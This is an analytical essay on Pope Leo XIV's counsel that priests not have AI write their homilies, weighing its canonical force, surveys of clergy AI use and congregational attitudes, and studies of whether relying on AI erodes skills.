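The extent of this power is open to some argument. The canon speaks of the exercise of preaching, and a priest might say that writing a homily is not yet preaching. A bishop could avoid most of this objection by making a rule about the text the priest delivers at Mass. Enforcing that rule would be harder. Canon 764 allows a bishop to restrict a priest's permission to preach, but a bishop cannot tell from a homily's dullness alone whether AI wrote it, because many priests have written dull homilies unaided.

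Church authorities have issued formal rules about AI in other cases. Catholic World Report's *Brazil archbishop establishes rules for use of AI in archdiocesan communications* (2026) describes an archbishop's directive that AI must respect the truth about a person's appearance, voice and statements. Axios' *The pope moves to police AI* (2026) reported in April that Vatican City also has formal guidelines. The same article mentioned the February remark, and readers could easily have taken it for part of the Vatican's regulation of AI.

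### Why advice from a bishop still matters

Many priests would not feel free to ignore their bishop's wishes just because he had not put them in a decree. Canon 273 obliges clergy to show reverence and obedience to the pope and to their own bishop. For the diocesan priests of Rome, the pope is also their bishop, although the cardinal vicar handles most of the diocese's business. At ordination, a diocesan priest promises respect and obedience to his bishop and the bishop's successors. Melone had made that promise to Leo in person less than nine months before the meeting.

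This is a good reason to take the advice seriously, but it does not make the advice an order. If every recommendation from a bishop were binding, he could not offer an opinion or think aloud with his priests, and Leo plainly wanted to do both. Catholic moral teaching has long distinguished between a command, which a person has to obey, and a counsel, which leaves the decision to the person who receives it. A priest should honestly consider the reasons for his bishop's counsel, ask whether they apply to him, and be slow to conclude that they do not.

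Some priests could reach that conclusion in good faith. A priest from abroad might pray over the readings, write his homily in his own language, and have a language model correct his Italian. He has used his brain and is sharing his own faith, so he seems to meet both of Leo's concerns. A priest who has a model write an eight-minute homily on the prodigal son to save himself the work has a much weaker case, even without a formal ban.

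Leo was speaking to the clergy of one diocese, Rome, in answer to a question about parish life in a big city, but Kimani, NDTV and GMX all wrote that he was addressing "Catholic priests". A priest in Nairobi or Manila also owes the pope respect, but he has less reason to treat the remark as a request made to him, because he was not in the audience and his own bishop may see the matter differently. Leo's reasons are not specific to Rome, however, and if they are sound, they apply equally in other dioceses.

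## How clergy use AI for sermons, and how congregations respond

Clergy who say they use AI to prepare sermons may mean anything from asking a chatbot to explain a Greek word to having it write the full text. Having it write the full text leaves the preacher far less to do.

### One Gospel, several uses

The Second Sunday of Lent fell on 1 March 2026, ten days after the pope met Rome's priests. The Gospel for that day is Matthew's account of the Transfiguration. Jesus takes Peter, James and John up a high mountain, where his face shines like the sun and Moses and Elijah appear beside him. Peter offers to put up three tents. A voice from a cloud tells the disciples to listen to Jesus, and they fall to the ground in terror. Jesus touches them and tells them not to be afraid.

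A priest might start by asking a language model why Peter wants to build tents at the Transfiguration. It will probably point to the Jewish Feast of Booths, when families live in temporary shelters in memory of Israel's years in the desert. The priest should check this in a printed commentary, which would give much the same answer, because language models sometimes invent facts and references. He still has to decide whether the tents matter to anyone in his parish, and write the homily. Thomas Schlag, a theologian in Zurich, described a similar habit to the Swiss church newspaper reformiert. (2026). He had asked ChatGPT for arguments for and against celebrating communion online, most of which he already knew, and used the list to check his own preparation.

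The priest could go further and ask the model for ideas. Pauline Media Studies' *AI and Preaching* (2026), a Catholic guide for preachers, offers sample requests for this same Sunday. In one, the preacher asks for echoes between the day's readings and Eucharistic Prayer II, one of the prayers a priest can say over the bread and wine. In another, he asks how the hymn "Gift of Finest Wheat" reflects the idea of self-offering in the Mass. The model returns a list, and the priest chooses from it. The danger is that a tired priest may stop there, because choosing from a list is much easier than praying with a passage.

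*Preaching and AI*, an article on the preachers' website Working Preacher, recommends asking a chatbot for a standard sermon on the text and then trying to write a better one. For the Transfiguration, the standard sermon would probably be that everyone has mountaintop moments and must come back down to ordinary life. A priest who reads it before writing his own knows which homily his parishioners have already heard several times.

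Suppose he then writes his own homily. He has noticed that only Matthew has Jesus touch the frightened disciples, and he has spent part of the week with a parishioner in hospital, so he writes about touch. He can then use the model as a critic. Working Preacher suggests asking it to outline the draft, mark the clumsy parts and sum up the message in a sentence. If the summary is about glory, he hasn't made his theme clear and needs to rewrite. Pauline Media Studies also recommends using AI to imagine how parishioners of different ages or backgrounds might hear the homily. The model's answer would only be a guess, though, and he could ask a teenager instead.

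An outline is different if the priest asks for it before he has written anything. The model might produce three parts, on the light, the voice and the way down. The priest still has to supply the sentences and examples, but the outline already gives him the passage's main point, which Francis and the Vatican's handbook wanted him to find through meditation.

Some preachers use AI to write parts of their sermons. Naomi Sease Carriker, a Lutheran pastor in North Carolina, compared the weekly sermon to "a mini research paper" in Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025). She once had AI write a complete sermon and decided not to preach it, but she does use AI for openings and endings. In the Transfiguration homily, AI could write an opening paragraph about mountains and a closing call to courage, while the priest writes about the hospital visit in between.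 He would then have to make the AI's paragraphs sound like him and check that they lead to his point.

When the priest relies on AI most heavily, he asks for an eight-minute homily on Matthew 17 for a parish in suburban Rome and gets a complete text in seconds. He still has to check the doctrine, cut what he would never say, and deliver it. If he types in the story of the hospital visit, the model can include it, and parishioners will hear about something that happened to him in words he did not choose.

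The amount of text AI produces is a poor guide to how much of the work the priest has handed over. A critique of a finished draft may be longer than a three-line outline, but the critique comes after he has found his theme, and the outline comes before. Judged by timing, using AI to look things up or critique a draft clearly counts as AI-assisted preparation. A ready-made outline is a borderline case, even though the priest writes every sentence himself.

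### How many clergy do it

Most of the figures describe Protestant pastors in the United States, and several come from organisations that sell to churches. *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most careful sample. For it, Lifeway Research, which belongs to a Southern Baptist publisher, telephoned pastors from a random sample of all Protestant churches. Barna, a Christian polling company, published *New Research* as part of a series with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. Barna also worked with Pushpay, which sells church software, on *How Church Leaders Are Using AI (And What Concerns Them Most)* (2026). The highest figures are in ChurchTechToday's *The 2026 State of AI in the Church* (2026), which reports a survey the site ran with two groups that promote AI in ministry.

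| Survey | Who answered | When and how | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeway Research | 1,003 Protestant pastors | Telephone, 2–24 September 2025 | Own current use of AI for ministry | 10% regular users, 32% experimenting |
| Barna, with Gloo | 442 Protestant pastors | Online, December 2025 | Tasks for which they use AI | 50% brainstorming, 36% biblical or theological research, 24% writing or editing sermons |
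| Barna, with Pushpay | 1,306 Protestant and Catholic church leaders | The two companies' own networks, November and December 2025 | Whether their church uses AI | 33% |
| ChurchTechToday | 509 church leaders, 39% of them lead or senior pastors | 2026 | Whether those who preach have used AI in sermon preparation | 64% |

The surveys disagree on how many pastors use AI. Lifeway found that 56% did not use it, while Barna put the figure at only 13% three months later. Growth in use cannot explain much of the gap. Lifeway asked pastors to pick the one phrase that best described their use of AI for ministry. Barna counted separate tasks, including graphic design and scheduling, so a pastor who once made a poster with AI could count as a user. People who answer surveys online may also be more at ease with new technology than those who answer by telephone. Scott McConnell, Lifeway's director, said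 in Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) that some pastors may use AI without knowing it, because so many everyday tools include it.

The ChurchTechToday figures need the most caution. Only 2.4% of those leaders said they avoided AI entirely, whereas 38% of Lifeway's pastors were ignoring or deliberately avoiding it. The organisers' wider network includes an online community of more than 8,100 people interested in AI for churches, and if many respondents came from there, the survey would overstate AI use. Its trend over time is more useful. The share of preachers who had used AI in sermon preparation rose from 43% in 2024 to 64% in 2025 and stayed there in 2026, so about a third had not tried it for this purpose, even among enthusiasts.

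Barna's 24% is the best of these figures for sermon writing, but it combines pastors who have a model write the text with those who have it tidy up their own. Barna's summary says that AI sermon writing has nearly doubled since 2024, but as Barna acknowledges further down, the earlier figure of 12% was the share of pastors who felt comfortable using AI to write sermons, not the share who did so. Christianity Daily reports that more than 41% of pastors in the December survey used AI in Bible study or sermon preparation. These answers suggest that perhaps two in five American Protestant pastors used AI somewhere in their preparation by the end of 2025, and that far fewer let it write the sermon.

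Use also varies widely among Protestants. In Lifeway's survey, 18% of pastors in Holiness churches, which grew out of Methodism, used AI regularly, compared with 6% of Baptist pastors. Pastors of congregations with 250 or more people were more than twice as likely to be regular users as those with 50 to 99. Pastors of churches with fewer than 50 people were the most likely to be ignoring AI.

None of this shows how many Catholic priests use AI for sermons. The survey with Pushpay included some priests, but Barna's summary combines their answers with those of Protestant leaders. *Morale, Leadership, and Pastoral Priorities* (Vaidyanathan, Cranney and colleagues, 2025) describes a large survey of American priests by the Catholic Project, a research group at the Catholic University of America. The survey drew 3,516 replies in 2022, and the researchers went back to the same priests in 2025 to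 ask about morale, leadership and pastoral priorities. Adding a question about AI to a future round would provide much better evidence than anecdotes.

Figures for Protestant clergy could overstate or understate AI use among Catholic priests. Catholic homilies tend to be much shorter than evangelical sermons, so they take less work to write without AI. But priests often preach on weekdays as well, and because the Lectionary assigns the text, they can ask a chatbot for a homily without having to think of a topic.

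Pastors' worries also differ from the pope's. Lifeway read out six possible concerns about AI in ministry, and a majority of pastors chose each one. The two most common, neither of which Leo mentioned, were that AI content needs editing because it may contain errors (84%) and that reliable sources are hard to ensure (81%). The least common, at 55%, was that God has always shared his Word through people and AI is not a person, which is the concern closest to Leo's second reason. Lifeway did not offer loss of skill, Leo's first reason, as an option.

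### The case for limited use

Fr Brendan McGuire, a Catholic pastor in California, said in a July 2026 podcast, America Magazine's *Should priests use A.I. for homily help?* (2026), that if a priest gives a homily without spending any time writing it, ChatGPT and Claude are "gonna do a better job than you". McGuire is a former technology executive, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, invited him and other religious leaders to advise on ethical guidance for the model, according to Mares in *Meet the Silicon Valley priest advising tech companies on artificial intelligence ethics*. That connection is relevant when he recommends or praises such products, though his comparison is plausible.

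McGuire compares a model with a priest who has not prepared, and Francis had already called such a preacher dishonest and irresponsible. The argument is therefore at least as strong a case against lazy priests as it is for AI. It also concerns the quality of the words. Todd Brewer, a New Testament scholar, made a similar judgement in the first weeks of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT is coming for religion* (Crary, 2023) reports that Brewer asked for a Christmas sermon quoting Martin Luther and Barack Obama, among others, and thought the result better than several he had heard in church, but found that it lacked human warmth.

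The other Catholic sources are more cautious. After Leo's remark, Martínez-Bordiú (2026) interviewed a bishop and several priests, most of them Spanish, for *Preach from the heart, not with AI-generated homilies, priest says*. All saw some use for AI and none wanted it to replace the preacher, but they disagreed about which uses were acceptable.

At a meeting of Latin American bishops in Santo Domingo, Bishop Alberto Figueroa of Arecibo, Puerto Rico, was asked to preach on St Joseph a few minutes before Mass. A priest saw his dismay and offered to have AI write the homily. Figueroa thought it was a joke, then refused. He did use the tool to review *Patris Corde*, Pope Francis's letter on St Joseph, and by his own account preached "quite acceptably". He distinguishes using AI to find a reference from giving it work that he thinks only effort and prayer can do. His case supports the argument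 for limited use, because he had no time to reread the letter and would otherwise have had to preach from memory.

Fr Alfonso Peña, of Seville Cathedral, accepts AI as a source of ideas and inspiration, so long as the homily comes from the priest's relationship with God and his people. Fr Mario Fernández Torres, of Madrid, seems to go further. He wants priests to take "the text" to prayer, make it more personal and let the Holy Spirit breathe pastoral life into it. If "the text" can include an AI draft, he would let priests start with one and pray over it afterwards. Fr Francisco Javier Bronchalo, of Getafe, near Madrid, would not allow an AI draft. He thinks that asking ChatGPT for a homily impoverishes what the people receive.

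Fr Ignacio Amorós, who does much of his preaching online, sees a drawback even in using AI for research. He agrees that AI can find a biblical text or draw ideas together in seconds, but he thinks the slow work of searching and reading gives God room to speak to the priest. On this view, a priest who hands the whole search to AI loses part of his preparation. Amorós does not rule out AI research, and his objection is weaker where the search is purely mechanical, such as looking up the verse number of a passage the priest already knows by heart.

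Protestant pastors told Barna that preaching and teaching were among the most meaningful parts of their work, but that events, administration, and managing staff and volunteers took up most of their hours. A pastor could also save time by letting AI draft the newsletter and the rota, and spend that time on the sermon. This use of AI avoids both of Leo's objections, since the priest would exercise his brain more on the homily.

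### Whether listeners can tell

Listeners have often failed to recognise an AI sermon, though the evidence comes mostly from preachers' informal trials. In early 2023, Joshua Franklin, a rabbi on Long Island, told his congregation that he was about to deliver a plagiarised sermon, then asked afterwards who had written it. Nobody seemed to know, Crary reports, and several people clapped when he named ChatGPT. According to the Swiss Christian site Jesus.ch, a pastor called Seidelmann also delivered a ChatGPT sermon, but without warning his congregation. He had asked for a New Year sermon that addressed the past year's problems but ended hopefully. He thought the first version was poor and generated more until he got a tolerable one. One churchgoer later admitted that he or she had noticed nothing.

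A Lutheran priest got a different result when he preached an AI sermon, according to a scholar in Bulldog News' *The Automatic Faith Project* (2025). He phoned his parishioners during the week to admit it and ask whether they had noticed. Many said that something had seemed different, though they could not say what. The story is second-hand, and people who have just learned that a sermon came from a machine can easily remember having had doubts, so this is weak evidence that they could tell at the time.

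A proper test would give listeners unlabelled human and AI sermons, ideally from the same preacher, and ask them to guess which were which. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) describes a larger experiment than Franklin's, with a similar result. It tested public health messages, some written by AI, on 1,500 people. Readers did not suspect AI when the text was of professional quality and nobody mentioned AI. Parishioners may do better than these readers, because homilies are more personal than health advice and regular churchgoers know their priest's turns of phrase. But the language models of 2026 write much better than the one Franklin used, and a priest can give them his old homilies to imitate.

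### Whether they mind once they know

People can object to AI sermons even if they can't recognize one. Jackson, Yam and colleagues tested this objection in three studies, published in 2023 as *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*. They started from a theory that people adopt a religion partly because its leaders do things that would make no sense without belief, such as fasting or giving up marriage. A machine makes no such sacrifices, so they expected people to find it less credible and to become less committed to their religion after hearing it.

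The first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar preaches. The researchers paid 398 visitors 1,000 yen each (about eight dollars) to fill in a survey, and invited them to donate some of the money to the temple. Of those who had just heard Mindar, 68% donated, compared with 80% of those who had heard a human priest. However, the two groups heard different sermons, and only 39% of Mindar's listeners believed in God, compared with 62% of the priest's. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier donations, but such adjustments cannot remove every difference between the groups.

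The second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, avoided most of these problems. A robot and a human gave the same sermon on different days, in random order. Among the 239 visitors, those who heard the robot gave less money, and fewer agreed to hand out flyers. They also rated the temple itself as less credible, which might worry a parish priest more than a low opinion of the robot. Because the researchers randomised days rather than individual visitors, and had only two weeks, a few unusual days could have affected the result.

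The third study comes closest to testing how people respond to an AI-drafted homily. The researchers recruited 274 Christians online and showed them a sermon that one of the researchers had written. They told some participants that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. All the participants then imagined hearing it at their own place of worship. On a ten-point scale, religious commitment averaged 6.41 with the human label and 5.41 with the AI label. The author's credibility differed much more, averaging 7.55 with the human label and 4.40 with the AI label. Both groups had read the same sermon, so the label alone caused these differences.

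Even so, readers who thought much less of the author scored only a point lower on commitment. The researchers attributed the drop to readers' belief that the AI had less of a mind, which made it seem less credible and likeable. One of the three statements used to score credibility was that the author believes the sermon's message, which is close to what Leo said parishioners look for in a priest.

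None of the three studies tested how people respond when a priest they know reads out a text written by a language model. That priest would still be celibate, and his parishioners may have seen him at a deathbed the same week. On the researchers' theory, such acts give plenty of evidence that he believes, so one borrowed text might do him little harm. But his parishioners might instead feel more let down by him than by a robot, from which they expected nothing.

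Congregations may also think less of a preacher who uses AI only for help. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found an "AI penalty" in everyday communication. People judged the sender less favorably whether AI had created the whole message or only helped with it.

Churchgoers disagree about whether it is wrong for pastors to use AI for sermons. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September 2025 online survey of 1,200 American Protestants who attend church at least monthly. In the survey, 44% agreed that it was fine for their pastor to use AI "to help in sermon preparation", 43% disagreed, and the rest were unsure. Opponents felt more strongly, with 24% strongly disagreeing and 16% strongly agreeing. Men were much more accepting than women (53% against 37%), and people aged 30 to 49 were more accepting than those over 65. Weekly attenders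 were a little less accepting than those who come less often.

The word "help" probably made the statement easier to agree with. It could mean anything from checking a date to writing most of a draft, and people who agreed might still object to a sermon their pastor had not written. McConnell said in Christianity Today that more than five in six had at least some hesitation, a count that includes everyone who did not strongly agree. That seems to overstate their hesitation, since people often choose "somewhat agree" in surveys without having serious doubts.

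Opinion may also be changing. In an older Barna poll cited by Scripps News, 52% of Christians said they would be disappointed to learn that their church used AI. In Barna's more recent research, nearly half of practising Christians said they would trust AI with their own spiritual growth. Pastors now seem warier, with 71% telling Barna they felt cautious about AI, compared with 36% of practising Christians.

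Figures for Catholics are scarce here too. ACS Technologies, which sells software to parishes, surveyed 1,500 Americans in March 2026, of whom 21% were Catholic. *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026), the company's announcement, reports that Catholics were most open to AI for communications, administration and data analysis, and less open to it where it seemed to replace human relationships. The announcement gives no percentages for this and does not mention homilies.

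The best-known public trial of AI worship, at a Protestant convention in Fürth, Germany, in 2023, had no human preacher. More than 300 people filled a church for a 40-minute service that ChatGPT had largely written. An avatar on a screen above the altar preached with a blank face and a flat voice, according to Grieshaber's *Hundreds attend church service generated by ChatGPT to find out*. Jonas Simmerlein, the theologian who organised the service, told reporters it was "a pretty solid church service", according to ABC 17 News. *AI won't be replacing your priest, minister, rabbi or imam*, in The Conversation, quotes one attendee who said it had "no heart and no soul".

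Simmerlein also surveyed attendees. *Sacred Meets Synthetic* (Simmerlein, 2024) reports that most responses were sceptical, but some described spiritual experiences. Complaints included a lack of personality and emotion, which could apply as much to the avatar as to the text. Reactions online were harsher. *AI in the House of God* (Information Matters, 2025) describes an analysis of thousands of YouTube comments on AI-led services and reports that most comments were strongly opposed. The commenters are not a representative sample of churchgoers, and most had presumably never attended one of the services.

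A preacher who uses AI also has to decide whether to say so, and when. In the experiment on health messages, people who were told at the start that AI had written the text found it less credible and remembered 17% less of it, but they did not lose confidence in the institution behind it. *The disclosure dilemma* reports that when people found out only afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. Announcing that AI drafted a homily may therefore make listeners less attentive to it, but letting them find out later could do more lasting damage to their trust in the priest.

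In the ChurchTechToday survey, 46% of church leaders had not disclosed their use of AI to their congregations in any form. Some of them may use it only for newsletters and posters, which few parishioners would expect to be told about.

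## The argument that an unused brain weakens

The first reason Leo XIV gave was that the brain, like a muscle, needs exercise. As an argument against AI-drafted homilies, this depends on three claims: that mental abilities decline without use, that a priest who has a language model draft his homilies doesn't exercise his ability to prepare them, and that priests need that ability. The argument also assumes that the loss outweighs whatever the priest gains, since he could accept all three claims and still think he had better uses for his time.

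Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, as people do when they write a shopping list or use a calculator. Deskilling means losing an ability because a tool now does the work. Offloading is often sensible and need not lead to deskilling. A priest who preaches from notes has offloaded the job of remembering what to say, and few people would worry about his memory. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a paper on lung medicine, lists offloading among the mechanisms behind deskilling, along with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answers without checking them.

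### Where the comparison with muscle holds

Muscles and skills both depend on practice, and the benefits of practice are fairly specific. Cycling strengthens the legs but does little for the arms. A priest who stops preparing homilies will still use his brain to hear confessions, settle disputes and manage the parish's finances, so he is unlikely to become less intelligent in general. He might lose the ability to find something in a passage of Scripture to say to his parish. Leo moved from "the brain" to "this ability" within one sentence, and his warning is more plausible about the ability.

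The comparison is weaker on how decline happens. An arm in plaster gets visibly thinner within weeks, but people who have not swum for ten years can usually still swim. A muscle also gains nothing when a machine lifts the weight, but a person can learn a lot from a machine that does part of the thinking if he pays attention to how it reaches its answer. A priest who used a chatbot this way might understand the Gospel passage better than before.

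### Brain activity while writing essays

The experiment closest to the pope's remark is in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). Over three sessions, 54 people wrote essays while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brains' electrical activity. One group used a language model, another used a search engine and the third used no tools. Connectivity, roughly how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked, was strongest in the people who wrote unaided and weakest in those who used the language model. The language model group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them accurately.

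Weaker connectivity during the writing suggests that these people were doing less mental work, which is the point of using such a tool. It doesn't show that they had become less able to write without it. To see whether the effect lasted, the researchers held a fourth session in which people swapped conditions. Those who had used the model now wrote unaided, and their connectivity was reduced in two of the measured frequency bands. But only 18 people took part in this session, counting the swaps in both directions. The former model users were also writing without tools for the first time in the experiment, while the unaided group had already done it three times, so some of the difference could come from practice with the task.

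Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argued for a more conservative reading of the results in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Scientific American reported in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment. The trouble with quoting is the more practical finding for a priest, because he needs to remember what he said in a homily if a parishioner later asks what he meant.

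### Practising with a machine that gives answers

Other researchers took the AI away and measured what people could do alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one such trial with mathematics pupils at a high school in Turkey. The trial took place in autumn 2023 and covered nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils who practised with ChatGPT solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without it, but then scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic. Bastani and colleagues thought that pupils had tried to use the chatbot as a "crutch".

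Another group used a version that gave hints but withheld the answers. These pupils solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, but did no better or worse on the test. The hints seem to have prevented the harm without adding any lasting benefit. The trial covered one school and one subject. Its pupils were still learning the material, so it shows AI interfering with learning a skill rather than causing the loss of one already learned.

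Experienced adults can also learn less when AI does the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

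The programmers who had worked without AI scored an average of 4.15 points higher out of 27, a standardised difference of 0.74, or about three-quarters of the typical spread in scores. The gap is about 15% of the total marks, though Shen and Tamkin describe it as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67%. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding mistakes in code. The programmers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

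How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four programmers who only asked it for code and pasted in the result averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the answer averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

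*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems, any of which they could skip.

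| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, no AI earlier | Solved, AI earlier | Skipped, no AI earlier | Skipped, AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could qualify by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap was 6 points instead of 17. The difference in how often people skipped problems was small enough to be chance. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI.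 Here too, people had chosen how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Each experiment took about a quarter of an hour, which is too short a time for anyone to forget how to do fractions. The participants with AI had missed some practice, and they may also have become less willing to struggle after a run of instant answers. Liu and colleagues tested them straight away, so the effect might have worn off by the evening. The participants' pay did not depend on getting the answers right, whereas a priest has a stronger reason to persist because he has to stand up on Sunday in front of people he knows.

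*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Much else changed for students in those ten years, but the result suggests that the harm from missed practice can last longer than a quarter of an hour.

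### Doctors who already had the skill

Leo warned about losing an ability, and the best-known evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

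The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the drop came more from reduced attention than from forgetting what an adenoma looks like.

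But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below their earlier rate without it. That difference could be chance, but lost skill alone would not easily explain it, because the AI should have made up for at least some of the loss. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who also saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

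*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling. A later Norwegian trial tested for deskilling and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third, so their detection rate barely changed.

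The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first. The doctors did better while using the AI but learned little from it. The trial had so few doctors that it could have missed a modest loss of skill, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

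The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. Mori worked on both studies, so the suggestion doesn't come from an entirely separate team. If deskilling does fade, a priest could stop using the chatbot and recover his old ability fairly soon. Muscles also recover with exercise, so this fits Leo's comparison well, though it makes his warning less alarming.

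### When AI helps people learn

AI can also strengthen an ability when someone sets it up to teach. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the classrooms used Google's AI tutor in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Those classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, a sizeable gain for so short a time. Google was testing its own product, but the team had registered its plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out flattering results.

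*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years, found a much smaller effect. Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, where an AI tutor called Khanmigo offered guidance without giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what Khan Academy achieves without AI. The comparison pupils also got remedial teaching, often with other software, which left less room for a difference.

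Most of the Tennessee pupils hardly used the tutor. The typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days when they practised, and pupils turned to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In Sierra Leone, the teachers had made the AI part of the lesson, whereas pupils in Tennessee had to notice that they were confused and then ask for help. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students do not use it that way.

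Some students are keen to learn, and Oreopoulos and Low also describe an experiment in which Harvard undergraduates learned about twice as much physics from a purpose-built AI tutor as in a well-designed class, at least on a test taken immediately afterwards. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports another mathematics experiment, in which results on a later test were most encouraging when AI help was built into a system that made pupils master each exercise, though the gains were only marginally significant.

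A priest could set up something similar for himself. He could tell the chatbot to write none of the homily and to question him about the passage until he can say in a sentence what the passage is about. He would probably think more that way than if he skimmed a commentary. But no teacher will make him do it, and the same chatbot will write the whole homily if he asks it to late on a Saturday evening.

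### What a drafted homily leaves unused

None of these studies tested preachers, and their findings may not apply to homilies. Fraction problems have right answers, and a colonoscopy either finds a polyp or does not, but people disagree about what makes a good homily. A priest's preaching may also change so slowly that neither he nor his parishioners notice. Researchers could test the effect fairly by asking a group of priests to prepare a homily without AI, assigning half of them at random to use AI drafts for six months, and then asking everyone to prepare another without AI. Parishioners from elsewhere could score the homilies without knowing which priests had used AI.

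Until someone does this, the case has to rest on what preparing a homily involves. A priest reads the passage closely, decides what matters in it, thinks about what his parishioners need to hear, finds the words and delivers them. If a model writes the text, he still practises the delivery and uses some judgement when he edits, but it is easier to recognise a good homily than to write one. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment on short pieces of writing, such as a welcome email or a performance review, in which AI improved people's work but not what they later wrote alone. Reading good drafts every week may therefore do little for a priest's own writing.

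The claim that AI leaves the ability unused is much weaker for AI-assisted homilies. A priest who writes his own homily and asks a model to criticise it has done all the work Leo wanted him to do, and may then do more. The claim also has little to do with AI in particular. Priests could buy books of ready-made homilies long before chatbots existed, and a priest who read one out every Sunday got no more practice than one who reads out a chatbot's. A chatbot makes this easier, and also harder to notice because the text can mention the parish by name.

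A priest also practices some of the abilities he uses to write homilies when he explains the faith to couples before their wedding, speaks at funerals, teaches children and talks with people who doubt. Those abilities will probably decline more slowly if his week is full of this work than if he spends most of his time on administration.

The risk also depends on how long a priest has been preaching. A seminarian who lets AI write his practice homilies is in a similar position to the Turkish pupils, with better work now and less ability later. If he later wants to preach without AI, he has no old skill to recover. Liu and colleagues cite a paper on medical training that calls this failure to gain a skill "never-skilling". The evidence for it is fairly good, since it includes several randomised experiments.

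Someone who has been a priest for thirty years has preached about 1,500 Sunday homilies. The evidence that he would lose his ability to write them by using AI comes mainly from the Polish doctors, and the Norwegian trial weakens it. A few months of using AI drafts would probably do him little lasting harm, but no one has tested the effect of ten years.

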